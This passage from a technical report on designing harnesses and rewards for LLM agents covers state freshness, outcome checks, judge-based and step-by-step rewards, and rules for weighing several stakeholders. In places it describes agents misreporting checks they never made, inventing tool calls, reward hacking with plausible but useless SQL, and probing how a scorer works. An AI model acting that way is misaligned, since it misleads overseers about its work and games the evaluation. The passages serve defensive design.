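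Among responses that mentioned the missing value, the share that correctly asked for it rose from 68.8% to 83.2%. When the value was available, the trained model chose the right tool 97.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% before training, so it had not just learned to ask more questions. It also recovered better from errors. When a call to start a car's engine failed because the doors were unlocked, the trained model locked them and tried again, while the original model asked the user what to do.

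Training on task rewards alone raised the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter model invented tool use when no suitable tool was available, from 59.8% to 62.2%. The full method reduced this to 56.1%, so a harness that rejects calls to missing tools is still necessary.

### Stale and unverified information

A field in the state can go out of date between when the agent reads it and when it acts. The harness can guard against this with a freshness limit $L$, such as the 24 hours for the supplier registry in Besanson's sample. It stores each reading with its source and the time $\tau$ of measurement, and allows its use at time $t$ only if $t - \tau \le L$. The right limit depends on how often the fact changes. If a supplier's status changes once in 200 days on average, a one-day-old reading is out of date about 0.5% of the time.

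The designer also has to decide who fills in each field. A model can write that it has checked a supplier when it hasn't, but the harness can find out from its log of calls:

| Field | Filled in by | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Request's status and version | Harness, from the order database | Read again |
| Last registry lookup | Harness, from its call log | Compare its age with the limit |
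| Tool status | Harness, from recent calls | Test again if the reading is old |
| Reason for the purchase | Model, from the employee's message | Treat as unverified |

Agrawal and Nagpal (2026), in *Agent Harness Awareness*, tested whether models use such measurements. A model had to retrieve a record through one of two equivalent tools, or wait. The harness measured recent successes, delays and errors for each tool and showed how old the data were. The study covered 216 decisions, from three models in 24 situations each under three conditions:

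| What the model saw | Record retrieved | Mean excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 47 of 72 | 4,826 ms |
| The same fields with identical healthy values for both tools | 50 of 72 | 4,252 ms |
| The real measurements | 69 of 72 | 131 ms |

A tool's cost is its average delay in milliseconds, plus 10,000 times its recent failure rate, plus another 10,000 if the monitor has marked it as out of service. Excess cost is the chosen tool's cost minus the better tool's cost. The penalties make up most of these figures, so the figures don't measure time saved.

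The placeholder condition shows that the real values helped, not just the presence of a status report. In the three cases where models with real data failed to retrieve the record, both tools were faulty and the model chose to wait, which counted as a failure. In a smaller test that used real network calls with deliberate faults, models retrieved the record in 9 of 9 cases with real data, 5 of 9 with placeholder values and 6 of 9 with only the task.

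This is good evidence that models can use a clear status report to make a simple choice. A few lines of code could pick the healthier of two equivalent tools, and Agrawal and Nagpal recommend leaving routine switching to such code. They didn't test tools that differ in ways that matter to the task, where a model is more useful. They also didn't vary the delay between measurement and action, so their results can't help a designer choose a freshness limit. In their design, the harness checks the current state again just before it runs the call.

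### How much the harness should provide

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, compared three harnesses for ALFWorld:

| Harness | Tool descriptions | Added to each observation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One line each | Nothing |
| Middle | One line each | List of tools valid now |
| High | Preconditions and uses | List of tools valid now, and the object the agent is carrying |

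More information improved success for all three untrained models. The trend mostly continued after training. With one training algorithm, a 3-billion-parameter model using the high harness beat a 7-billion-parameter model using the low one by 14.1 points.

Adding the information only after training worked much less well than training with it. With the same algorithm, the larger model scored 22.5 points higher when it trained with the high harness than when it trained with the low one and switched to the high one afterwards. This result is a measured example of the mismatch described in Section 2. The designer should settle the format of the state before training begins.

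The harness also affected how well agents handled changed tools. After training, Kim and colleagues renamed the 13 tools and merged them into five. With their other training algorithm, the larger model lost 17.3 points under the high harness, falling from 86.9% to 69.6%. It lost 45.2 points under the middle harness and 47.8 under the low one, mostly because it wrote calls in a format that didn't exist.

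These results don't show which addition helped most, because the high harness changes both the descriptions and the state. The list of valid tools also comes from the simulator, which has complete information about the household. A company's harness can calculate this list only from data it can read. It can check whether a request is open but can't confirm that a payment is authorised. The object the agent is carrying is easier to supply, since a program could work it out from earlier actions.

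### Two requests with the same summary

Suppose the purchasing agent has to keep unauthorised payments at zero. It checks a supplier in the registry and finds everything in order, but the approval tool fails and works again only the next morning. The table shows two versions of this history:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June, 16:00: registry result | Supplier approved until 31 December | Supplier approved until 30 June |
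| 30 June, 16:05 | Approval tool fails | Approval tool fails |
| 1 July, 09:00 | Approval tool works | Approval tool works |
| Summary in the agent state | Request open, supplier approved, tool working | Request open, supplier approved, tool working |
| Direct payment now | Authorised | Unauthorised |
| Best action | Approve, worth 10 | Ask a manager, worth 6 |

On the afternoon of 30 June, the word "approved" was enough, because both histories had the same best action. It was no longer enough the next morning, because the update had discarded the end date, which had not affected the decision the day before.

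An agent that sees only the summary has to treat both requests alike. If it approves both, it makes an unauthorised payment. If it asks a manager about both, it earns 12 instead of 16. The 24-hour freshness limit doesn't help, because the registry reading is only 17 hours old. The agent needs to know when the fact itself expires, which it can't tell from the age of the reading.

### Finding equal states that need different actions

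The designer can look for this mistake in the logs if they contain the full history as well as the state. To do this, the designer groups steps with identical states, works out the right action for each step from its full history, and flags any group in which the right actions differ. The right action can often be worked out from a written rule, such as one that forbids paying a supplier whose approval has expired. Otherwise, someone can try the permitted actions in a test copy of the system or ask an expert.

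Rare cases may not appear in the logs. If one request in a thousand involves an approval that expires during the episode, a designer needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It is faster to create the pair of histories, as Lu and colleagues do for training. The designer takes a recorded history, changes one fact in a tool's result, such as the approval's end date, and runs the state update on both versions.

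To test a state update, the designer can run it on two histories that differ in one fact that should change the agent's next action. If the resulting states are identical, the update has lost the fact. If the states differ but the agent still does the same thing, the policy isn't using the fact. More training can help with the second problem but not the first, because the policy can't learn to use a fact that is missing from the state. When the state is a written summary, its wording can vary between runs even if the facts are the same, so the designer has to check whether a reader could recover the changed fact from the summary.

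A program can make these changes to every field of every tool result in turn, so it can reveal facts that nobody thought to include in the state. For the purchasing agent, the fix is to store the end date and have the harness compare it with the current date right before any payment. The two histories then produce different states, and the harness blocks the second payment even if the model tries to make it.

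## Specifying the reward for one objective holder

The reward is the quantity that the optimisation is meant to maximise, so it has to express what somebody wants. The simplest case has a single objective holder, meaning one person or body whose interests count. For the purchasing agent, this is the buyer. Section 7 deals with conflicts between people.

### From the final state to a check

The designer can start by writing down what should be true when the episode ends. For the purchasing agent:

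- the request has either one order or one recorded refusal;
- any order matches the supplier and amount in the latest version of the request;
- no other company record has changed.

A program can check all three conditions by comparing the database before and after the episode. The last condition detects extra changes, which *Δτ-Bench* (Section 3) does not check for.

Some outcomes, such as telling a customer about a fee, are not recorded in a database. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks both the database and what the agent said. The agent must change the same entries as a reference solution and leave the database in the same final state. It must also mention any information the task requires it to pass on.

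A check like this isn't a complete reward, because an agent that declined every request would always pass it. The designer also has to assign a value to each outcome. The purchasing agent's outcome values are still 10, 6 and 0, as in Section 1, and an episode that fails the check gets a reward of 0. Unauthorised payments remain a separate cost. Section 8 discusses penalties used in place of constraints.

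### What each kind of reward can miss

| Reward | What it scores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | The final state | Harm along the way, and anything the database doesn't record |
| Partial credit | The share of requirements met | That the missing part may make the rest worthless |
| Step-by-step reward | Each call | Good solutions that differ from the reference, and valid calls that achieve nothing |
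| Model as judge | The record of the run, read by a language model | False claims that the record doesn't expose |

An outcome check is usually the reward closest to what the objective holder wants, but a weak agent may fail every attempt and get no signal about which one came nearest to passing. The other rewards give more frequent feedback, though some of it concerns things the objective holder doesn't care about.

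### Combining a check with a judge

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine an outcome check, partial credit and a judge. Their system, Agent World Model, used a language model to write 1,000 small simulated services, each with its own database, tools and tasks. For each task, a program compares the database before and after the run. GPT-5 then gives a verdict based on the program's findings and the record of the run.

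| How the episode ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| The judge finds the task completed | 1.0 |
| The judge finds it partially completed | 0.1 |
| The judge finds an error by the agent or the environment | 0 |
| The agent makes a malformed call, and the episode stops at once | −1.0 |
| The server returns an error, and the episode stops at once | 0 |

When an episode ends normally, every action in it receives the final reward. Malformed calls include calls to tools that don't exist and calls whose arguments don't match the tool's declaration.

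The low value for partial completion is meant to keep the agent aiming for the whole task. If failure scores 0, an agent that is certain of partial completion should still try for full completion whenever its chance of success is above 10%. If partial completion scored 0.5, that chance would have to be above 50%.

The training algorithm weakens this effect. Wang and colleagues use GRPO, which scores each run relative to its group (Section 2). If one of four runs partially completes the task and the others fail, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the best run scores +1.73. It would also score +1.73 if it had fully completed the task and received 1.0. The difference between 0.1 and 1.0 matters only in groups that include both partially and fully completed runs.

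The format rules require a successful tool call in any run of several turns, so they penalise an agent that rightly declines to call a tool because none fits. On the part of a function-calling benchmark that tests for unwarranted calls, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% after training. Wang and colleagues think the format rules probably caused this drop, although the smaller and larger models' scores hardly changed.

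They also trained models with the judge alone and with the program alone. These are success rates at the first attempt on *τ²-Bench*, in per cent:

| Source of the reward | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.8 | 26.4 | 36.7 |
| Judge alone | 15.7 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| Program alone | 14.9 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Judge and program | 22.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 |

The combined reward did best at every model size. Training on either source alone left the largest model worse than before, so training on a poor reward can be worse than not training at all. The comparison is imperfect because the program-only reward gave no credit for partial completion.

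Wang and colleagues tested how consistent a judge's verdicts are by having three models each judge 100 runs five times. Two verdicts by GPT-5.1 on the same run agreed 95.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the open model Qwen3.5. High agreement makes the reward less noisy, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

### Rewarding each step

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, score tool calls directly, without a judge. A call gets a third of its validity score if the tool exists, a third if the required arguments have the right types, and a third if it runs without error. The coverage term is the share of a reference solution's steps that the agent completed in a valid order. Smaller terms reward choosing the right tools and argument values.

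The weakness of coverage is that extra calls can only raise it. An agent that tries every tool will probably match more of the reference steps than one that stops when it has finished. Abdelaziz and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for calls beyond an allowance $B$:

$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -0.5\,\frac{\max(0,\, n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n^* + \lceil 0.5\, n^* \rceil,$$

where $n$ is the number of calls the agent made, $n^*$ is the number in the reference solution and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A task with four reference calls has an allowance of 6. An agent that makes 9 calls gets a penalty of 0.25, which shrinks to 0.0375 after multiplying by the term's weight of 0.15. Completing one more of the four steps adds 0.125. Leaving the other terms aside, the three surplus calls still pay off if they have more than a 30% chance of completing another step.

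Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the penalty by retraining a 4-billion-parameter model with different versions of it:

| Penalty | BFCL (function calling) | *τ²-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| With the allowance above | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 |
| For every call beyond $n^*$ | 22.4 | 25.5 |

The strict penalty did worse than no penalty on both benchmarks, probably because hard tasks need some exploratory calls. The test covers one small model, and no variant rewarded only the final state, so the results can't show whether step-by-step rewards are better than an outcome check.

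This kind of validity score would be misleading for the purchasing agent, because an unauthorised payment with the right arguments runs without error and receives the full score.

### When the agent optimises the proxy

A proxy is something that tends to accompany success and is easier to measure. Reward hacking happens when an agent earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure.

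Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BIRD-RL*, looked at this in SQL debugging, where an agent repairs a faulty database command. It can run commands on a live copy of the database before submitting an answer. The basic reward is the share of tests that the submitted answer passes. Three other versions added up to 0.2 for runs that passed no tests:

- partial correctness gave 0.1 if the command ran and up to 0.1 for using the same tables and columns as the reference answer;
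- a model judge scored both the investigation and the answer;
- a rubric gave 0.1 if the command ran and up to 0.1 for naming known bugs.

All three proxies lowered the final success rate, shown here in per cent:

| Reward | All 500 tasks | Queries | Data management | Personalised functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 44.4 | 46.1 | 45.3 | 40.4 |
| With partial correctness | 42.8 | 45.8 | 41.3 | 37.6 |
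| With a model judge | 41.4 | 45.8 | 38.7 | 34.0 |
| With a rubric | 42.0 | 45.4 | 40.0 | 36.2 |

Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which the agent learns to write plausible commands that don't solve the problem. This is plausible because a command that just returns the number 1 runs without error, so it would earn 0.1 under two of the three schemes. However, the table shows only lower success, and the differences are 8, 15 and 12 tasks out of 500. Stronger evidence would be a proxy score that rises during training while the share of tests passed stays flat or falls.

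Capping the proxy reward at 0.2 also offers less protection than it seems to. If four runs all fail every test, they get the same basic reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from. If proxy rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 are added, GRPO normalizes them to advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and everything the model learns from that group comes from the proxy. This happens most on hard tasks, where failed groups are common.

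Qu and colleagues conclude that an accurate reward matters more than a frequent one in SQL debugging. Their basic reward does give partial credit, so an answer that passes half the tests earns 0.5. It differs from the proxies because each test checks part of what the user asked for.

An agent with general tools may also be able to investigate the scoring program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the scorer worked. The designer should keep the scoring code and its answers on a system that the agent's tools can't reach, and test that separation like the other access limits in Section 2.

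### Correctness, price, delay and preference

Even a single objective holder usually wants several things. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Orchestrator, to answer questions by calling search tools, programs and larger language models. Its reward covers correctness, price, delay and the user's preferences among tools.

For each run $\tau$, the method records whether the run solved the task, its price and duration with a minus sign, and how often it used each tool. It then rescales each measurement $m_k$ to lie between 0 and 1 across the batch of runs on the same task, and adds the results using the user's weights $p_k$:

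$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_k p_k\, \frac{m_k(\tau) - \min m_k}{\max m_k - \min m_k} & \text{if the run solved the task,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each weight lies between 0 and 1. A user who worries about privacy might put a high weight on a search tool that reads only local files. An unsolved run always earns 0 and a solved one can't earn less, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early to save money or time. But each call to a preferred tool increases the reward for a solved run, so a high weight can encourage unnecessary calls unless the user also puts weight on price or delay.

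| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | *τ²-Bench* | Price per question (US cents) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator, the same model after training | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 with basic tools only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of hard academic questions, and FRAMES tests reasoning about facts. Prices and times are averages over these two benchmarks. The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because both agents could call the same tools and larger models. Training raised all three scores and cut the price by two-thirds. The comparison doesn't show how much each term of the reward contributed.

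Orchestrator also followed users' stated preferences better than the other models tested. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 46.7 for following preferences, compared with 40.2 for the next best model. Su and colleagues measured this with a version of the preference reward, so the test is close to what they trained the model to do.

### How units can reverse a ranking

Suppose two runs of the purchasing agent place the same correct order. Run A costs €0.30 in model and tool fees and takes 2 minutes. Run B costs €0.10 and takes 5 minutes. The designer gives 1 for a correct order and subtracts price and delay with equal weights:

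| Units | Run A | Run B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros and hours | 1 − 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.67 | 1 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.82 | B |
| Euros and minutes | 1 − 0.30 − 2 = −1.30 | 1 − 0.10 − 5 = −4.10 | A |

With equal weights, an hour is worth €1 in the first row and €60 in the second. Run A costs 20 cents more and saves 3 minutes, so it is better if an hour is worth more than €4 to the buyer. The designer should ask the buyer what an hour is worth and convert everything to euros before adding. In the second row, an agent that gave up immediately would score 0 and beat both successful runs.

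Rescaling each measurement, as Su and colleagues do, removes this problem because hours and minutes then give the same result. But the value of a minute then depends on the other runs in the batch, so a failed run that earns nothing can change which of two successful runs the training favours. With equal weights on price and delay, runs A and B tie if they are the only two. If a failed run that cost €2.10 and took 5 minutes is added, the price difference between A and B becomes small relative to the range, and A wins by 1.9 to 1.0 on those two terms. If the failed run instead cost €0.30 and took 32 minutes, B wins by the same margin.

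### Long tasks

Discounting can make an agent prefer a quick, poor result to a slow, good one. Suppose an agent can buy from the first supplier it finds and save the company €50 at its third step, or compare quotes and save €80 at its fifteenth. Seen from the first step, the two savings are worth:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | First supplier | Comparing quotes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | €45.1 | €39.0 |
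| 0.99 | €49.0 | €69.5 |

The preference changes at a $\gamma$ of about 0.96. For a task that has to end, $\gamma = 1$ with a separate penalty for any delay that matters is the better choice, unless the buyer loses money with every step the agent takes.

A step limit has a sharper effect. If the harness stops this agent after 8 steps, comparing quotes saves nothing. In Agent World Model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded the 20-step limit on 13.7% of tasks. Such failures may reflect the limit more than the agent's ability. With a fixed limit, the state should also include the number of steps left, because an agent with two steps left should choose differently from one with twelve.

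Other consequences appear only after the episode ends. If an employee returns the goods two weeks later, the final-state check has already counted the order as a success. The designer can wait two weeks before calculating the reward, which slows down training, or use the immediate check and regularly compare its results with later returns. Besanson's sample specification similarly compares throughput with the audit pass rate.

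### Building, attacking and repairing a reward

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a report, may have no reference answer. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) has language models build a separate reward for each task and test it before use.

Three models read the task and list what a good result requires, then revise their lists after seeing a few initial attempts. The system merges the lists into pass-or-fail tests for things that must be correct and graded rubrics for quality. Another component assigns each item a check, which can be a program or a model's judgement of specific evidence. The check returns a verdict and the evidence behind it. For example, if a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92%, the check recalculates the rate from the source data, gets 78%, and reports both numbers. The system also distinguishes wrong answers from missing evidence and from checks that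 failed to run.

The system then attacks its own reward with three kinds of case: correct results that should pass, results with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other models label the cases without seeing the reward's verdicts. Where the reward and the label disagree, the system proposes a repair and accepts it only if

- the reward still agrees with every label it agreed with before;
- the repair fixes at least one disagreement;
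- no case is left without a verdict.

The system freezes the reward once the attacks stop finding errors or their budget runs out, so an easier standard can't raise later scores. The agent then revises its work using the checks it failed, and a panel of models ranks the candidates. A new candidate replaces the ordinary attempt only if it ranks higher and fails no test that the ordinary attempt passes.

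| Result | WorkBuddy Bench Office (50 tasks) | Claw-Eval (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, ordinary attempt | 81.1 | 89.4 |
| Mean score, selected result | 82.2 | 91.5 |
| Gain, with 95% confidence interval | 1.2 (−1.6 to 4.0) | 2.0 (0.9 to 3.2) |
| Tasks passed in all three runs | 45.0% → 54.0% | 78.4% → 83.7% |
| Pairs where the reward didn't reverse the grader's order | 82.3% | 80.5% |

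The gain in mean score is clear only on Claw-Eval. A variant that always delivers the revised version passed all three runs on even more tasks (56.0% and 87.5%), but its mean score was lower. The system makes many more model calls than a single attempt, and Feng and colleagues didn't compare it with other ways of using the same amount of compute.

The repair rule protects wrong labels as well as right ones, and nobody measured how accurate the labels were. If none of the three models identifies a requirement, the attacks are unlikely to reveal that it is missing. The agreement figures may also be too favourable, because the system may have had access to some of the evaluated results while building the reward. Feng and colleagues suggest using the frozen reward for reinforcement learning but haven't tested it. Training would test the reward for flaws much more heavily than a few revisions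 do.

A designer can use the same kinds of case on a reward written by hand. For the purchasing agent's check, a short list might be:

| Kind of case | Final records | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | One order that matches the latest version of the request | Pass |
| Correct | The manager refused, and there is a recorded refusal and no order | Pass |
| Error | One order for the wrong amount | Fail |
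| Near miss | One order that matches the version before the employee's last edit | Fail |
| Near miss | Two identical orders, each of which matches the request | Fail |

A check that only looks for a matching order would get the second and last cases wrong. The designer should keep the list and rerun it after every change to the check, the tools or the database.

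## Specifying a reward for several stakeholders

The reward in Section 6 measured only how well an outcome served the buyer. But the purchasing agent spends the company's money, so the finance department also has a stake in what it does, and the buyer and the finance department won't always want the same thing. When an agent has several stakeholders, the designer lists them, estimates how well each outcome serves each of them, and chooses a rule for combining the estimates.

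### Listing the stakeholders

In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) start their design process for business agents by asking who the stakeholders are, what each wants, who will use the system, and which stakeholders are its principals, meaning those it should benefit most. The designer defines the objectives only after answering these questions.

The purchasing agent's principals are the buyer and finance. Employees submit the requests, managers spend time on them, and suppliers want to keep their prices confidential. Not all of these interests need their own term in the reward. For example, the reward already accounts for managers' time because the buyer assigns a lower value to asking. Confidentiality fits better among the constraints in Section 8.

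Benthall and Clark also recommend that the designer check the finished objectives by assuming the agent achieves all of them and looking for perverse results, including changes in how the stakeholders behave.

### Scoring each outcome for each party

| Action | Value to the buyer | Value to finance |
|---|---|---|
| Approve directly | 10 | 2 |
| Ask a manager | 6 | 8 |
| Decline | 0 | 5 |

Finance likes a reviewed purchase best and an unreviewed one least. Its scores leave out unauthorised payments, which remain a separate cost.

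The designer can check such scores by asking each party to compare gambles. Finance's 5 for refusal is halfway between 2 and 8, so finance should be equally happy with a refusal or a coin toss between direct approval and a manager's review. If finance clearly prefers the refusal, 5 is too low. Similarly, the buyer should find a manager's review as good as a 60% chance of direct approval and a 40% chance of refusal. Scores that pass these tests are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and their probability-weighted average ranks uncertain outcomes by that party's preferences.

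The tests don't show how one party's units compare with the other's. If finance doubled all its scores, the scores would still represent the same preferences.

### Three rules for combining the scores

A weighted sum gives the buyer's scores a weight of $w$ and finance's a weight of $1-w$. Approving then scores $10w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 8w$, and asking scores $6w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 2w$. The two are equal at $w = 0.6$. Declining never scores highest, because asking is better for both parties.

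Under a strict priority order, the agent does what is best for one party and considers the other only to break ties. With a floor, the agent maximises one party's value while keeping the other's at or above a set level. Suppose finance must get at least 6 on average. If the agent approves a share $p$ of requests directly and asks about the rest, finance gets an average of $8 - 6p$, so $p$ can be at most one third. When $p$ is one third, the buyer gets an average of $\tfrac13 \times 10 + \tfrac23 \times 6 = 7.33$.

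| Rule | What the agent does | Buyer | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, buyer's weight below 0.6 | Always asks | 6 | 8 |
| Weighted sum, buyer's weight above 0.6 | Always approves | 10 | 2 |
| Priority to the buyer | Always approves | 10 | 2 |
| Priority to finance | Always asks | 6 | 8 |
| Average floor of 6 for finance | Approves one third, asks about two thirds | 7.33 | 6 |

The weighted sum can't single out the compromise in the last row. At a weight of exactly 0.6, every mixture of approving and asking scores 6.8, and at any other weight one action scores highest. Decisions therefore stay the same as the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5, then all change between 0.59 and 0.61. In a real company the shift would be more gradual, because different kinds of purchase would have different thresholds.

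The result depends on the units, as with price and delay in Section 6. If finance doubled its scores, the agent would switch at 0.75 instead of 0.6. Doubling the scores wouldn't affect a priority order, and the designer could keep the floor's effect by raising it to 12.

A priority order can impose a large loss on one stakeholder for a tiny gain to another. If asking were worth 9.99 to the buyer, an agent that put the buyer first would still approve, and the buyer would gain 0.01 while finance lost 6. A priority order makes sense when one interest should override another, which is rarely true of two departments in the same company.

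The floor in the example protects finance only on average, and finance still gets 2 on a third of requests. If it had to get 6 on every request, the agent would always have to ask, and the buyer's value would fall to 6. An advantage of the average floor is that people can discuss the trade-off. As finance's average rises from 2 to 8, each extra unit lowers the buyer's average by two thirds of a unit. (Section 9 writes such a floor as a constraint in a CMDP.) The floor doesn't replace the budget for unauthorised payments, since approving a third of requests directly would still produce about 1.7 such payments per 100 requests.

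### What Harsanyi's theorem justifies

The best-known argument for a weighted sum is a theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955. In the version given by Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, each party's preferences and the combined preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. If every party is indifferent between two options, the combined preferences must also be indifferent. It follows that

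$$V(x) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(x),$$

where $V_i(x)$ is the value of option $x$ to party $i$, $V$ is the combined value, and $c$ and the weights $w_i$ are constants. The same weights apply in every state and to every policy.

The theorem justifies the form of the rule but doesn't determine the weights, which need not even be positive. Pitis chose the indifference condition partly because it lets the combined preferences go against a sociopath's when everyone else is indifferent. To guarantee positive weights, the designer needs a stronger condition, under which an option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes must also rank higher overall.

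The other two rules each break one of the axioms. Independence implies that a mixture of two options can't be better than both, yet under the floor the best policy is a mixture of approving and asking. Continuity implies that a better option stays better if it comes with a small enough risk of something worse. With the buyer first, an option that is equally good for the buyer and much better for finance is ranked lower if it carries any risk to the buyer.

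The theorem counts against floors only if its axioms are right for a group. They are more convincing for one person than for two departments, each of which may reasonably want to get its way some of the time. Pitis notes that the independence axiom is disputed even in general. So the theorem is a good reason to use a weighted sum when the parties accept that a large enough gain to one can make up for any loss to the other, and a weak reason otherwise.

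### Parties who discount the future differently

Harsanyi's theorem is about preferences over whole futures. An agent that acts step by step also needs a reward for each step, and this causes a problem when the parties have different discount factors.

Suppose two parties have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and start with equal weights. Seen from the first step, a reward $t$ steps later counts for $0.9^t$ with one and $0.5^t$ with the other. The second party's weight relative to the first is therefore $(0.5/0.9)^t$:

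| Steps from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight of the second party | 1 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A fixed Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, so it has to combine the two parties' interests in the same proportions whenever a state recurs. In the table, the proportions must change with the number of steps taken. Both conditions can hold only if the discount factors are equal. Pitis proves more generally that, if the parties may discount differently, no combined preference can at once satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, stay consistent over time and ignore the past.

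His example is a person who chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a factor of 0.9. Adding the two totals gives these values:

| Plan | Value seen from today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the weights are reset to equal tomorrow, the best plan will again be to play for one day and then work. Someone who recalculates every day therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

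If the weights carry over instead, tomorrow's calculation gives work a weight of 0.9 and play a weight of 0.5. Working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing for one more day first is worth 2.68, so the person sticks to the plan. The designer can build this in by adding one number per party to the state and updating it at every step:

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma},$$

where $y_i$ starts at 1 and multiplies party $i$'s initial weight, $\gamma_i$ is that party's discount factor and $\gamma$ is the factor for the combined reward. Pitis leaves the choice of $\gamma$ as an open question about values.

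For many language model agents, a simpler solution is to use a discount factor of 1 and a separate penalty for delay, as Section 6 recommended for tasks that have to end. If both parties accept this, a fixed reward works even if they want different penalties for a day's delay. The designer should check that they accept it, because a constant penalty per day isn't the same preference as discounting.

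### Parties who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what can happen when people's probabilities differ, using the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and neither cares about the colour.

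If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer the second policy in advance, although it is a bet that one of them will lose. A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot give both of them an expected 27.

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, only if the weights shift towards whoever predicted the observations better:

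$$w_i(t) \propto w_i(0)\, P_i(o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that party $i$ gave in advance to what the agent then observed, given the agent's actions. The agent also has to use each party's own beliefs when it estimates that party's value.

The results can be strange, because late deliveries can change what the agent does even though punctuality has no effect on either party's scores. Suppose the buyer expects 2% of orders to arrive late, finance expects 10%, and they start with equal weights. After five punctual orders, the buyer's weight is 0.605, so the agent stops asking managers and starts approving. If the sixth order is late, the buyer's weight drops to 0.23 and the agent goes back to asking.

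Researchers have called this area negotiable reinforcement learning, as in the title of *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Desai, Critch and Russell also studied parties whose beliefs differ. Pitis objects that when the agent has better information than the parties, the bargain in that work is worse for them as a group, and suggests trying to reconcile the parties' probabilities first.

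That is better for a company, because it can count late orders in its own records. Shifting weights suit parties who can't settle a disagreement and would still honour the bet after losing it. Critch and Russell mention the second condition, which two departments with the same chief executive may not meet.

### Estimating satisfaction separately from weighting it

When no database records how satisfied each stakeholder is, developers often use a language model as a judge. Section 6 covered judges for a single objective. With several stakeholders, a judge's overall score also depends on an unstated choice of how much weight each one gets.

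Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, tested how stable such scores are for group travel plans. They took 60 plans for two, three, five or eight travellers and rewrote each in 55 ways that changed the presentation but not the content. In one case, discussing the same three travellers in a different order raised the score from 3.5 to 5.5. The table gives the variance of one judge's scores across rewrites of the same plan, for plans of medium or high quality:

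| Scoring method | Two travellers | Eight travellers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Separate scores, weights chosen by the judge | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Separate scores, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Separate scores, weights fixed for each request | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The last row is DecompR, the paper's own method. For eight travellers, scoring each person separately produced most of the improvement, and fixing the weights added a smaller amount. For two travellers, the single overall score was the most stable of the four, so scoring each party separately may not improve stability when an agent has only two stakeholders, though it would still record how each one fared.

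DecompR sets the weights before it sees any plan. It gives each traveller a difficulty score $d_i$, based on their firm requirements, their softer preferences and their conflicts with the others, and converts the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/\tau}}.$$

A larger $\tau$ makes the weights more equal. In the paper's example, three travellers with difficulties of 5, 1 and 3 get weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 at $\tau = 2$. A plan with satisfaction levels of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 for the three travellers scores 0.72 with equal weights but only 0.55 with these weights, because it serves the most demanding traveller badly.

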